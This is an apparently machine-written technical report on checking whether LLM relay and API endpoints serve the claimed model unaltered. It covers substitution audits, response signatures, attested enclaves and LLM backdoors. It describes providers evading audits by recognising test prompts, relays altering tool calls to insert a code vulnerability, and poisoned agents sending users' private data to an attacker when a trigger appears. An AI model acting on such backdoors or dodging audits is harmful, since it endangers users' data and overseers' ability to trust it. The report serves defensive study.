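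For 16 models, this test caught all 155 complete substitutions by a model from the same price tier or a cheaper one. It flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints and none of the 28 genuine endpoints in a later run. With no false alarms in 44 trials, the true rate could still be about 7%. An audit needs between 105 and 681 questions, depending on the model, and cost $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the preparation of the questions. In simulations of mixed routing, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of detecting a cheap substitute once it handled between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Fang and colleagues also audited 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven. On the worst endpoint, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the recorded answers 47.9% of the time, against 4.3% for the official API.

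AgentProv suits services that execute tool calls because it tests the part of the response that the software acts on. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. The main evaluation used 20 situations with 50 samples each and shuffled the order of the tools every time. If φᴿ and φˢ are the vectors of choice frequencies for the reference and the endpoint, the statistic is T = ‖φᴿ − φˢ‖². Shuffling the labels that mark each sample as reference or endpoint gives the threshold.

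The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs of 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. It also distinguished the models in all 36 pairs of nine closed OpenAI models. When Wang and colleagues added hidden system prompts to genuine models, the false-alarm rate was 7%, compared with 67% for Gao's test and 53% for Zhu's. A system prompt changes a model's choice of tool less often than it changes the model's wording.

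| Method | Reference | Sent to the endpoint | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole completions (Gao and colleagues) | Weights or official API | 250 requests | Median power 77% against quantised and watermarked models | 5% by design, 67% with hidden system prompts |
| Ranks (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | 100 requests | Average power 39–64% at 4 bits, 5–13% at 8 bits | 5% by design, 53% with hidden system prompts |
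| Single words (Bruckner) | Any trusted endpoint | 240 requests | About 90% of other models | 9.5% |
| Knowledge boundary (Fang and colleagues) | Official API | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 complete substitutions | 0 of 16 |
| Likelihood tails (Mei and colleagues) | Weights | 200 requests | Power of 69% or more against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | 6.9% at most |
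| Tool choice (Wang and colleagues) | Weights or official API | 1,000 requests | 630 of 630 complete substitutions | 7% with hidden system prompts |

The detection column doesn't show which method is best, because catching a complete replacement is far easier than catching one altered answer in ten. For a closed model behind a relay, the knowledge-boundary questions look like the best starting point, since they are cheap and still work when the prompt changes. For an open model, API-TAIL has the best evidence on partial substitution.

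### How many questions a mixed route takes

Suppose the hypothetical repair service has a set of questions that the genuine model answers correctly 95% of the time and the suspected substitute 55% of the time. If the relay sends a share ρ of requests to the substitute, accuracy drops from p₀ = 0.95 to p₁ = 0.95 − 0.40ρ. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the normal approximation gives the number of questions as

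n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

At 10% substitution, p₁ is 0.91 and n is about 225. On average, the genuine model would get 11 of those questions wrong and the mixture would get 20 wrong. The test would flag the endpoint at about 17 wrong answers.

| Share substituted | Expected accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | about 44 |
| 10% | 91% | about 225 |
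| 1% | 94.6% | about 19,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.996% | about 184 million |

When the share of substituted calls falls by a factor of ten, detecting the substitution takes nearly a hundred times as many calls. The last row uses the rate assumed earlier for tampering, one call in 10,000. At a million calls a month, the service would need about 15 years of traffic to detect substitution that rare.

These figures assume that the platform knows the 95% rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate by sending the same number of questions to the official API, it needs about 500 questions on each side to detect 10% substitution. At 1% substitution, the platform would be looking for a drop of 0.4 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues' pilot suggests that an honest relay could cause a larger drop by adding a single instruction. Asking 19,000 questions would make the difference statistically significant,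 but the platform still would not know whether substitution had caused it.

### Quantised models and providers that expect an audit

The calculation also assumes that the substitute is much worse than the genuine model and that the relay treats test questions like any others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when either assumption fails.

Text classifiers trained to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions were 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The test by Gao and colleagues had less than 20% power, or chance of detecting a substitution, against smaller 8-bit models even when they generated every response. Its power was higher against larger models,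 but fell to about 5% when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version. The test flags endpoints that serve the model they name at the same rate. The higher median power that Gao and colleagues reported also covers 4-bit and watermarked models, which are easier to detect.

How much this matters depends on why the platform is testing. A quantised model that matches the original on every benchmark probably does little harm to the average customer of the repair service. But it may still breach the contract, and it could behave worse in rare cases even if its average scores match.

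Asking the endpoint which model it serves fails for another reason. Models can often give their family name correctly but not their size or precision, and Cai and colleagues could usually override the name with a system prompt identifying the model as Llama.

A provider can also try to recognise the audit. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends matches to the genuine model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. The provider can therefore pass a test built from published questions perfectly while serving a different model for other prompts. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each token, give stronger evidence than text when the auditor has the weights for comparison. But the provider can stop returning them, or return genuine ones only for suspected audits.

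Auditors have responded with prompts that are harder to spot. Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each reference model and can reword them, but they do not claim protection against a relay that recognises every probe. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts and send each only once, because repeating a prompt may reveal the audit. They have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

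With an open model, a platform could avoid sending separate test traffic by scoring a random sample of the responses it has received to customers' requests. The relay could not treat the audited requests differently, because the auditor would choose the sample afterwards. This is feasible in principle because API-TAIL and the rank test both need only one response per prompt, but the platform would have to recalibrate them for prompts full of code and tool definitions.

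### Honest endpoints that fail

Most failed tests need investigation before anyone concludes there was fraud. Fang and colleagues ran genuine models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents, and Gao's test flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints. Changes of prompt and temperature do alter the distribution of text, so the test correctly rejected the narrow hypothesis that the endpoint's text matches the reference distribution. But the auditor wanted to test the composite hypothesis that the endpoint serves the named model under some combination of such settings.

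Hidden system prompts complicate even a composite test. In 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly documents its own system prompt. These are false alarms if the platform accepts such prompts, but if it is paying for an unmodified model, the audit has found a change it should know about.

Very small differences can also matter. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's interface dropped the space at the start of each response. This made the test based on matching positions flag the endpoint in every trial, and restoring the space cut the rate to 21%. Rounding in the model's calculations can also vary with the hardware and with which other requests run at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen, and the rest of the response can then differ. Cai and colleagues set the temperature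 so that the model always took the likeliest token, yet across 100 queries the responses from API services never exactly matched those from their local copies. Byte-for-byte comparison is therefore a poor test of whether two endpoints serve the same model.

All these difficulties also affect published failure rates. Wang and colleagues cite an audit in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints run by resellers failed verification. That audit relied mainly on LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of prompts. In Fang and colleagues' trials, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, so some of the audit's failures may have been false alarms. Other failures, such as a small GLM model answering under the name of GPT-5, look hard to explain innocently.

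The provider itself can also serve the right model badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in how the company served Claude that August and September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third, a compiler bug, could make the software drop the most likely token when choosing the next one. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting.

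These faults affected Anthropic's own API, the reference that an auditor of a Claude relay would have used. A test run while the faults were active could have flagged a relay that was working properly. The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong servers, its follow-ups tended to go there too. One customer could therefore encounter repeated faults while an auditor with another account saw none. It makes sense to repeat a failed test on a different day, check the reference against its own earlier answers, and then ask the relay about its settings.

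### What a pass supports

A pass means that the endpoint's average behaviour on the tested prompts, at that time and through that account, was too similar to the reference for the test to tell them apart. The strength of this evidence depends on the test's power. The platform should record a pass on 225 questions from the worked example as "no sign of substitution; a 10% share would have been caught four times out of five", together with the date, the prompts, the reference and the assumed substitute. Recording only "verified" would leave out these details. The result also goes out of date quickly, as Wu and colleagues' repeat test showed.

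Passing a test of this kind does not show that any particular response came from the named model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the tests by Gao's and Zhu's teams check whether outputs fit the reference model's distribution, without tying them to a shared random seed. A response from another model can also fit that distribution. Tying a particular response to a particular model requires the provider's cooperation, for example through verifiable inference or attested hardware.

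Passing the audit also does not establish the behaviour or transit claims. If the genuine model contains a backdoor, the reference contains it too, so comparing the two will not reveal it. A relay that passes because it serves the genuine model can still alter a single tool call.

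## Proving where a response came from with signatures and attestation

A digital signature can expose a relay that alters even one tool call, because the signature is sent with the response. The provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute the signature, a short value that depends on the exact content of the response. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one, so a relay cannot sign its own edits in the provider's name.

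### What the provider signs and what the platform checks

Liu and colleagues propose a signature of this kind for tool calls, modelled on DKIM, the system that mail servers use to sign email. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, it would cover the model identifier, the tool name, the arguments, the finish reason (why the model stopped, for example to wait for a tool's result) and a nonce, a random value that the client creates for one request. The check would go like this:

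1. The platform gets the provider's public key through a channel that the relay does not control.
2. The platform puts a fresh nonce in its request.
3. The model answers, and the provider signs the five fields together.
4. The relay passes on the response with the signature attached.
5. The platform checks the signature against the fields it received and the nonce it sent.
6. The platform executes the tool call only if the signature is valid. If the check fails or cannot run, it refuses the call. This is what *fail-closed* means.

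If the relay changes an argument, step 5 fails because the provider computed the signature from the original argument. If the relay replays an old response with its genuine signature, the nonce won't match. Removing the signature works only if the platform accepts unsigned responses, and to know it should reject them, the platform has to know in advance that this provider signs everything.

These five fields don't include the request, though. A relay could add "leave out the password check" to the platform's instructions and keep the nonce. If the model complied, the provider would sign a genuine answer to a request the platform never made, and all five fields would pass the check. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the request as well.

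### One altered edit, step by step

Luo and colleagues built a scheme called sign-c that ties each response to its request. It consists of a gateway in front of the model, which signs responses, and a *shim*, a small program beside the client, which verifies them. For each response the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the software executes. The function κ puts data into a standard form, so spacing and field order make no difference. H computes a hash.

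Luo and colleagues demonstrate the check on a real bug fix in Django, a framework for building websites. In the model's edit, one function returns `conditional_escape(value)`, which makes text from users harmless before it appears on a page. The relay changes this to `mark_safe(value)`, which tells Django to trust the text. The project's tests still pass, but an attacker could now plant a script in the page.

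The shim receives the altered edit c′ together with the original b and its signature σ. The signature on b is valid, because the relay has not touched b. The shim then computes H(κ(c′)) and compares it with the H(κ(c)) inside b. The two differ, so the shim discards the edit before the coding agent applies it. The relay could try something else:

| What the relay does | Why the shim rejects the response |
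|---|---|
| Changes the edit and updates b to match | σ is not valid for the new b |
| Sends a signed response from an earlier turn | The session or turn is wrong |
| Removes σ | The shim's stored settings require a signature |
| Sends the request to a provider with another key | σ does not match the stored key |

The relay can also withhold the response entirely. No signature prevents that, but the platform will notice that nothing arrived.

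All of this depends on the shim having the right key and settings before any traffic arrives. It can fetch them directly from the provider's domain over TLS or get them from its installation package. The package is only as trustworthy as whoever distributes it, so a platform should not install a shim supplied by the relay it wants to check.

### What sign-c leaves unsigned

For a response, κ keeps the finish reason and, in order, the identifiers, names and arguments of the tool calls. The signature does not cover the prose, the token counts or the fields that identify the model.

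Luo and colleagues chose this narrow scope because honest relays often reformat responses. They tested wider and narrower signatures on 439 pairs of original and tampered responses. A signature over the raw bytes failed whenever a relay reordered a field, and one that included the prose failed whenever a relay reformatted the text. A signature that left out the executed fields did not detect the tampering.

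This scope suits the repair service better than a chat product. A relay could rewrite every word of a medical answer without invalidating the signature, because the answer contains no tool call. Agents that execute code in the response text also need a wider version of κ.

Leaving out the model's name may also let a relay swap one of a provider's models for another. The stored key stops matching if the relay switches providers, but Luo and colleagues say that a provider needs only one key pair. If that key covers all the provider's models, a relay could request GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Astra and still receive a valid signature, unless κ keeps the model name when it processes the request. Luo and colleagues do not specify whether it does. Using a separate key for each model would solve the problem. So would signing the model identifier, which Liu and colleagues propose.

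#### Measured cost and false rejections

Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source relay. The shim rejected every tampered response in their coding tests, 353 from programming exercises and 58 from Django. The complete check, including optional encryption of message bodies, added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. That is 0.0167% of the median model time of 17.8 seconds, but it would be about 0.3% for a model that answers in one second.

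The shim also accepted all 694 untampered responses in a separate test. If those responses were independent, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as 0.43% with 95% confidence, or about 4,300 refused calls per million tool calls. A more important limitation is that the test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing. Many relays also reassemble streamed responses or convert between providers' formats as part of their normal service, and the false rejection rate on those relays is unknown.

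Luo and colleagues also ran the signing gateway themselves at the relay, so their figures come from a working prototype rather than a provider's servers.

### Recording permitted changes with AEX

Some relays change requests or responses with the customer's agreement. A company's gateway might add a policy instruction to every prompt, or collect a streamed answer and deliver it in one piece. In Guan's AEX, the party making the change signs a receipt for it.

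A commitment in AEX is a hash of a request or response in a standard format. Suppose the repair service sends a request with commitment A, and an approved relay adds an instruction, which changes the commitment to B. The relay signs a receipt for the change from A to B. The provider answers and signs a statement linking A, B and the commitment of its response. The service recomputes A from the request it kept, follows the receipt from A to B, and checks that the response matches its commitment. If anyone else changed the request along the way, the signed receipts will not account for that change.

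Similarly, the provider signs the original response, and each approved intermediary signs a receipt for its change. Unlike sign-c, AEX commits to the whole response object, including the prose, so every change to the content needs a receipt. The client can exempt some request fields, such as tracking numbers that a gateway adds. It can also require a signature, in which case a service that cannot provide one should return an error.

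Streamed responses need more machinery, because a relay could drop, reorder or cut off pieces. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes that starts from the request:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position, and ‖ means joining the two values. Changing any piece changes every later value in the chain. The signer can certify the chain partway through an unmodified stream, but if an intermediary has changed the output, the client must wait for the final signature. A platform should therefore not execute a tool call from a modified stream until the whole response has arrived and passed the check.

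A valid AEX signature does not establish whether the output is true, which weights and hardware produced it, or whether there were hidden prompts. Guan adds that the client may not see every intermediate version of the response, and that an approved change may be incorrect, unreasonable or larger than necessary. These two limits matter a great deal for tool calls. A receipt contains hashes of the response before and after the change, but the client may never see the earlier version. If a relay that the platform has approved replaces a test command with a deletion command and signs a receipt, the chain is complete and the check passes. A platform using AEX would be wise to allow receipts for changes to requests but refuse any response in which an intermediary has modified a tool call.

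There is also less evidence for AEX than for sign-c. Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulated provider. Median verification times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds across five scenarios, and all 100 timed runs passed. The results show that the protocol can work, but because the test involved no language model, they provide little evidence of how it would behave in a commercial service.

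### When the signer is dishonest

Luo and colleagues exclude a malicious provider from their threat model, whereas Cai and colleagues assume that the provider may substitute the model and hide the substitution from auditors.

A signature helps with the problem that Luo and colleagues study but does very little about the one that Cai and colleagues study. Suppose a provider runs GPT-6 Luna, writes "GPT-6 Astra" in the model field, and signs the response with its real key. The platform's check succeeds because the signed fields arrived exactly as the provider produced them, but the platform still has only the provider's word for which model ran.

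A valid signature doesn't rule out honest mistakes either. When Anthropic's software misrouted some Claude requests in 2025, signatures added as the responses left the company would all have been valid.

A signed model name still has some value against a dishonest provider. The provider cannot easily deny having made such a specific claim, so a customer who later proves substitution can show the claim to a court or a regulator. The signature also makes a failed identity test easier to interpret. If every test answer carried the provider's valid signature, the platform could stop suspecting the relay of altering the answers and question the provider. Under sign-c, which omits the name, the platform would have a signed tool call but no signed statement about the model.

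A careful log entry for a valid sign-c signature might read "the holder of this key produced these tool-call fields in this turn of this session". An entry that read "Response verified as GPT-6 Astra" would greatly overstate what the signature shows.

### A relay whose operator cannot read the traffic

Response signatures also don't protect the secrets in a request, because the relay reads them before the provider signs anything, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Xie and colleagues address both problems with AEGIS, a relay that handles plaintext only inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, which is an area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read or modify through the operating system.

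The platform needs a way to know which program is running in the enclave. The hardware provides this through *attestation*. It hashes the program as it loads and signs a statement containing the hash, known as the measurement, with a key that traces back to the hardware's maker. AEGIS uses this as follows:

1. The relay's operator publishes the source code of the enclave program, with instructions for building it, in a public log.
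2. The platform reviews the code, builds it and records the resulting measurement.
3. For each new session, a small program on the platform's side sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate.
4. If all three are right, the platform's program sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave asks the operator's ordinary software which provider account to use. That software supplies the account's credential and the name of a destination, but the enclave looks up the actual address in a list inside the reviewed program.
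6. The enclave forwards the request body unchanged and returns the response unchanged.

The certificate hash in step 3 prevents the operator from showing the platform a genuine enclave and then directing the traffic elsewhere. Checking before sending the prompt also matters, because a later check can't stop a password in the prompt from leaking. Some commercial gateways already run in enclaves, but Xie and colleagues point out that customers verify these gateways only after handing over the prompt.

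#### Tests of the attested relay

Xie and colleagues tried the attacks that Liu's team catalogued, including rewritten commands, swapped software packages and credential theft. All succeeded against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS. The whole attested path added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the same relay code outside an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, a size a coding agent could reach by sending many files.

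The enclave program has 851 lines, few enough for a customer to review. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since someone trying to hide a fault would probably make it subtler than these.

AEGIS has the practical advantage of requiring nothing from the provider. It does require the relay's operator to act, and an anonymous reseller has little reason to give up access to its customers' traffic. The operator can also still see the size and timing of encrypted messages. When a response arrives token by token, the message sizes can reveal the length of each token, and Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can reconstruct text from these lengths.

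The protection ends at the destination, which may be another relay. OpenRouter, one of the three services in the AEGIS tests, is a relay and can read requests that AEGIS hides from the first relay's operator. The platform should therefore check the enclave program's list of destinations for companies that only pass requests on.

### Running the model in an enclave

A provider can also run the model itself inside a TEE, which Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors support. The attestation can then cover the serving software and a hash of the weights, which gives the platform evidence about the identity claim even if it does not trust the provider. The enclave must also terminate the TLS connection or sign the response itself. Otherwise the platform learns only that a certain model is running somewhere, not that it produced this response.

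Cai and colleagues measured the cost for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100:

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

For a busy provider, throughput fell by just under 3%. These figures are for a small model on a single chip. The largest models run across many chips that must exchange data constantly, and their overhead could be different.

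A hash is useful only if the platform knows which model it belongs to. For an open model, the platform can download the weights and compute the hash. For a closed model, it has to rely on the developer to say which hash belongs to, for example, GPT-6 Astra. The developer's hash is still useful when another company hosts the model, because the developer can publish it without revealing the weights. When the developer hosts its own model, the platform can at least detect when the weights change.

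Few providers let outsiders inspect their serving software, and Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle. A measurement of secret software shows that the software has not changed, but not what it does. For example, the software might add a hidden prompt to every request.

#### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation moves the platform's trust from the provider to the hardware, and researchers have broken that hardware. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX enclaves by exploiting how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false statement about which program is running.

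Physical access makes such attacks easier. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to observe data travelling between a processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine attestation of Nvidia's processors too.

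Who has physical access to the hardware depends on the arrangement. The AEGIS prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the relay's operator rents a machine that Amazon keeps in its own data centre. A provider that runs its own hardware can open the case. This is a serious problem for attested inference, because the provider then has the best opportunity to attack the hardware and is also the party that attestation is meant to keep honest. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. A platform worried about a dishonest provider should prefer an enclave in a data centre that another company controls.

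### Recomputing the answer or proving the calculation

A platform with a copy of the weights could instead check a response by rerunning the model on the same prompt. Even genuine copies of a model rarely return identical text, so the Token-DiFR method in *DiFR* has the provider and the verifier use the same random seed.

To pick a token, the model first gives every possible token a score. The serving software then adds random noise to each score and takes the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can generate the same noise. If zⱼ is the verifier's total for token j, and t* is the token that the provider returned, the method computes

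δ = maxⱼ zⱼ − z_t*

If the verifier would have picked the same token, δ is zero. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one is picked, but δ is then small. A different model will sometimes return a token that the genuine model would have ranked far below its own pick under the same noise, and δ is then large.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the method needed at most a few thousand tokens to reliably detect every misconfiguration the researchers tried, even when the provider and the verifier used different graphics processors. Most single responses are shorter than that, so the verdict usually applies to a batch of responses. The verifier must run the full model on the text, but this is faster than generating the text because the model can score all the tokens in parallel.

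Some schemes use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token. SVIP, which Guan discusses briefly, uses them to identify an open model and adds a secret to make them harder to fake. TOPLOC, published in 2025, has the provider return a compressed fingerprint of these numbers, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which the verifier recomputes. Both require the provider to change its software and return data that ordinary APIs do not include.

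A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider prove that a committed set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or relying on trusted hardware. Cai and colleagues note that the overhead is substantial for large models. zkLLM reported in 2024 that a proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proofs for the 20 calls in a single repair could take five hours. Newer systems may be faster, but probably not by enough for a coding service to wait for a proof before executing each call. Such proofs are more practical for occasional spot checks.

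### A signed model file is not a signed answer

Developers can also sign a model's weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Someone who downloads the model can verify that the files are the ones the signer published.

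Verifying the signature on a model's files protects against a corrupted download or a file that somebody replaced on a hosting site. It does not show which model answered a request, because a provider could verify the signed files and later load different ones. It also does not show that the signer trained the model safely. A backdoor that was in the weights when the developer signed them will still be there after verification.

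For a platform that buys access through an API, signed files are useful when combined with attested inference. The developer's signature ties a model's name to a hash of its weights, the attestation shows that an enclave loaded weights with that hash, and a connection that ends inside the enclave ties the response to those weights. If any of these steps is missing, the platform has to trust an unverified claim about which model produced the response.

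### What a platform can get today

| Evidence | Who has to take part | Claim it can support | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response | Provider | Transit | About 3 ms per call |
| Relay in a TEE | Relay operator | Transit | About 6 ms for a small request |
| Model in a TEE | Provider | Identity, and transit if the connection ends in the enclave | 3% to 15% lower throughput on a small model |
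| Recomputation with a shared seed | Provider, and a verifier with the weights | Identity | An extra pass through the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider | Identity | Up to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 |

Provider signatures have the lowest overhead of the methods in the table, but major providers do not appear to have adopted them. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider whose API signed tool calls. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, did not include such signatures either. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised in October 2026, describes provider signatures as a future development. Neither source surveys every provider's documentation, so a smaller company may offer signatures.

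The effort of signing does not explain this. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in one extra response header and publish its key on its own website, leaving the rest of the API unchanged. They reported the problem to agent vendors, including Anthropic, and to the maintainers of new-api. Perhaps providers see little benefit in making resold access safer, since their direct customers don't use a relay.

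A platform cannot prove where a response came from on its own. It can install a shim to check signatures, but the shim has nothing to verify unless a signer upstream of the relay signs the response. A signature added by the relay would show only that the response had not changed since the relay signed it, which TLS already establishes.

The simplest way for the repair service to protect the transit claim is therefore to connect directly to the provider. If it needs a relay, it could run its own or look for an operator that offers an attested one. If it can use an open model, it could choose a host that runs the model in a TEE and publishes the measurements, which would also provide evidence of the model's identity. With a closed model on the developer's own API, the service has to trust the developer about which model produced the response.

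## Looking for hidden or unwanted behaviour in the genuine model

Suppose the repair service has moved to an open model in an enclave, and attestation shows that every response comes unaltered from the named weights. The service now knows it is still using the model it tested last week, so its test results stay valid for longer. But attestation doesn't show whether a particular comment in a customer's file would trigger unwanted behaviour in that model.

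### How little poison a backdoor needs

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by *data poisoning*, which means adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

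The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

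Producing gibberish is easy to teach, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. The study makes poisoning look easy, but it does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way.

A backdoor that acts through tool calls would worry the repair service more. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted such backdoors in open models that browse websites or use tools to handle requests from retail and airline customers. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to send private user data to the attacker's server. The table gives the share of tasks in which it did.

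| Where the attacker gets in | Customer-service tools | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 97%, with 100 poisoned examples and 4,000 clean ones | 99%, with 454 poisoned examples and about 45,000 clean ones |
| A backdoored base model that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| A tool or web page that a "teacher" model uses while producing training examples | 100%, with 200 poisoned examples | 92%, with 1,242 poisoned examples |

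In the last case, the attacker poisons the training data without editing the dataset directly. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks and train a smaller model on the recordings. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, the strong model follows them, and the recording becomes a training example. Before the poisoned training, the smaller model already followed the same instructions in 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks, so the training made an existing weakness much worse.

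Adding poisoned examples raised the leak rate abruptly. In the retail setting, 40 examples had no effect, 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused one in 97%. The poisoned models did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones. When the researchers rewarded one of them for completing tasks, its success rate rose from 35% to about 45% while its leak rate stayed above 99%, so a platform that tracked only the quality of results would have seen an improvement.

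Filtering the training data missed too many poisoned examples. The best of four guard models (language models that flag harmful content) caught 69% of the poisoned web examples in the last scenario. That would leave more than 370, and the attack had begun to work in the web setting with 225.

### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

Before relying on the model, the service can test it on prompts typical of its work. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the service can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/3,000. At a million calls a month, a rate below 0.1% could still mean up to about 1,000 failures.

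Now suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt per million. The chance that at least one of the 3,000 test prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the tests included the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 9.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The service's own traffic would contain the trigger by chance about once a month, but an attacker who knows the trigger can upload a project containing it at any time. The bound in the middle column applies only to the distribution of prompts that the service tested, and an attacker chooses prompts from outside that distribution. Relays that inject code only in certain sessions escape testing for the same reason.

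The bound also assumes that the service recognises every failure. If its reviewers or scanning tools detect only half of the insecure patches, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Testing 3,000 variations on 50 repair tasks also provides less evidence than testing 3,000 separate tasks, because the results are less independent.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More testing does not help against a sufficiently skilled attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for classifiers that assign each input a label of 1 or −1. The attacker delivers a classifier h̃ in place of h, the classifier that honest training would produce, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input x to an input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

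Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the honest version by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

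The construction uses a digital signature. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the backdoor controls the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as h does. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, and seeing earlier triggered inputs wouldn't help the tester make a new one.

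An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction does not hide it. The second theorem covers an auditor who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The attacker follows this method exactly but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case.

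The first theorem is more relevant to language models. It concerns classifiers, but a long prompt has plenty of room for a signature. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A provider could therefore probably hide a backdoor from its API customers. It could also leave the weights unchanged and put the signature check in its serving software.

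The second theorem does not cover today's language models, whose training adjusts all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their fully hidden backdoors would survive such training. Neither theorem shows that any model on the market has a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find.

#### Why poisoned examples cannot hide a signature check

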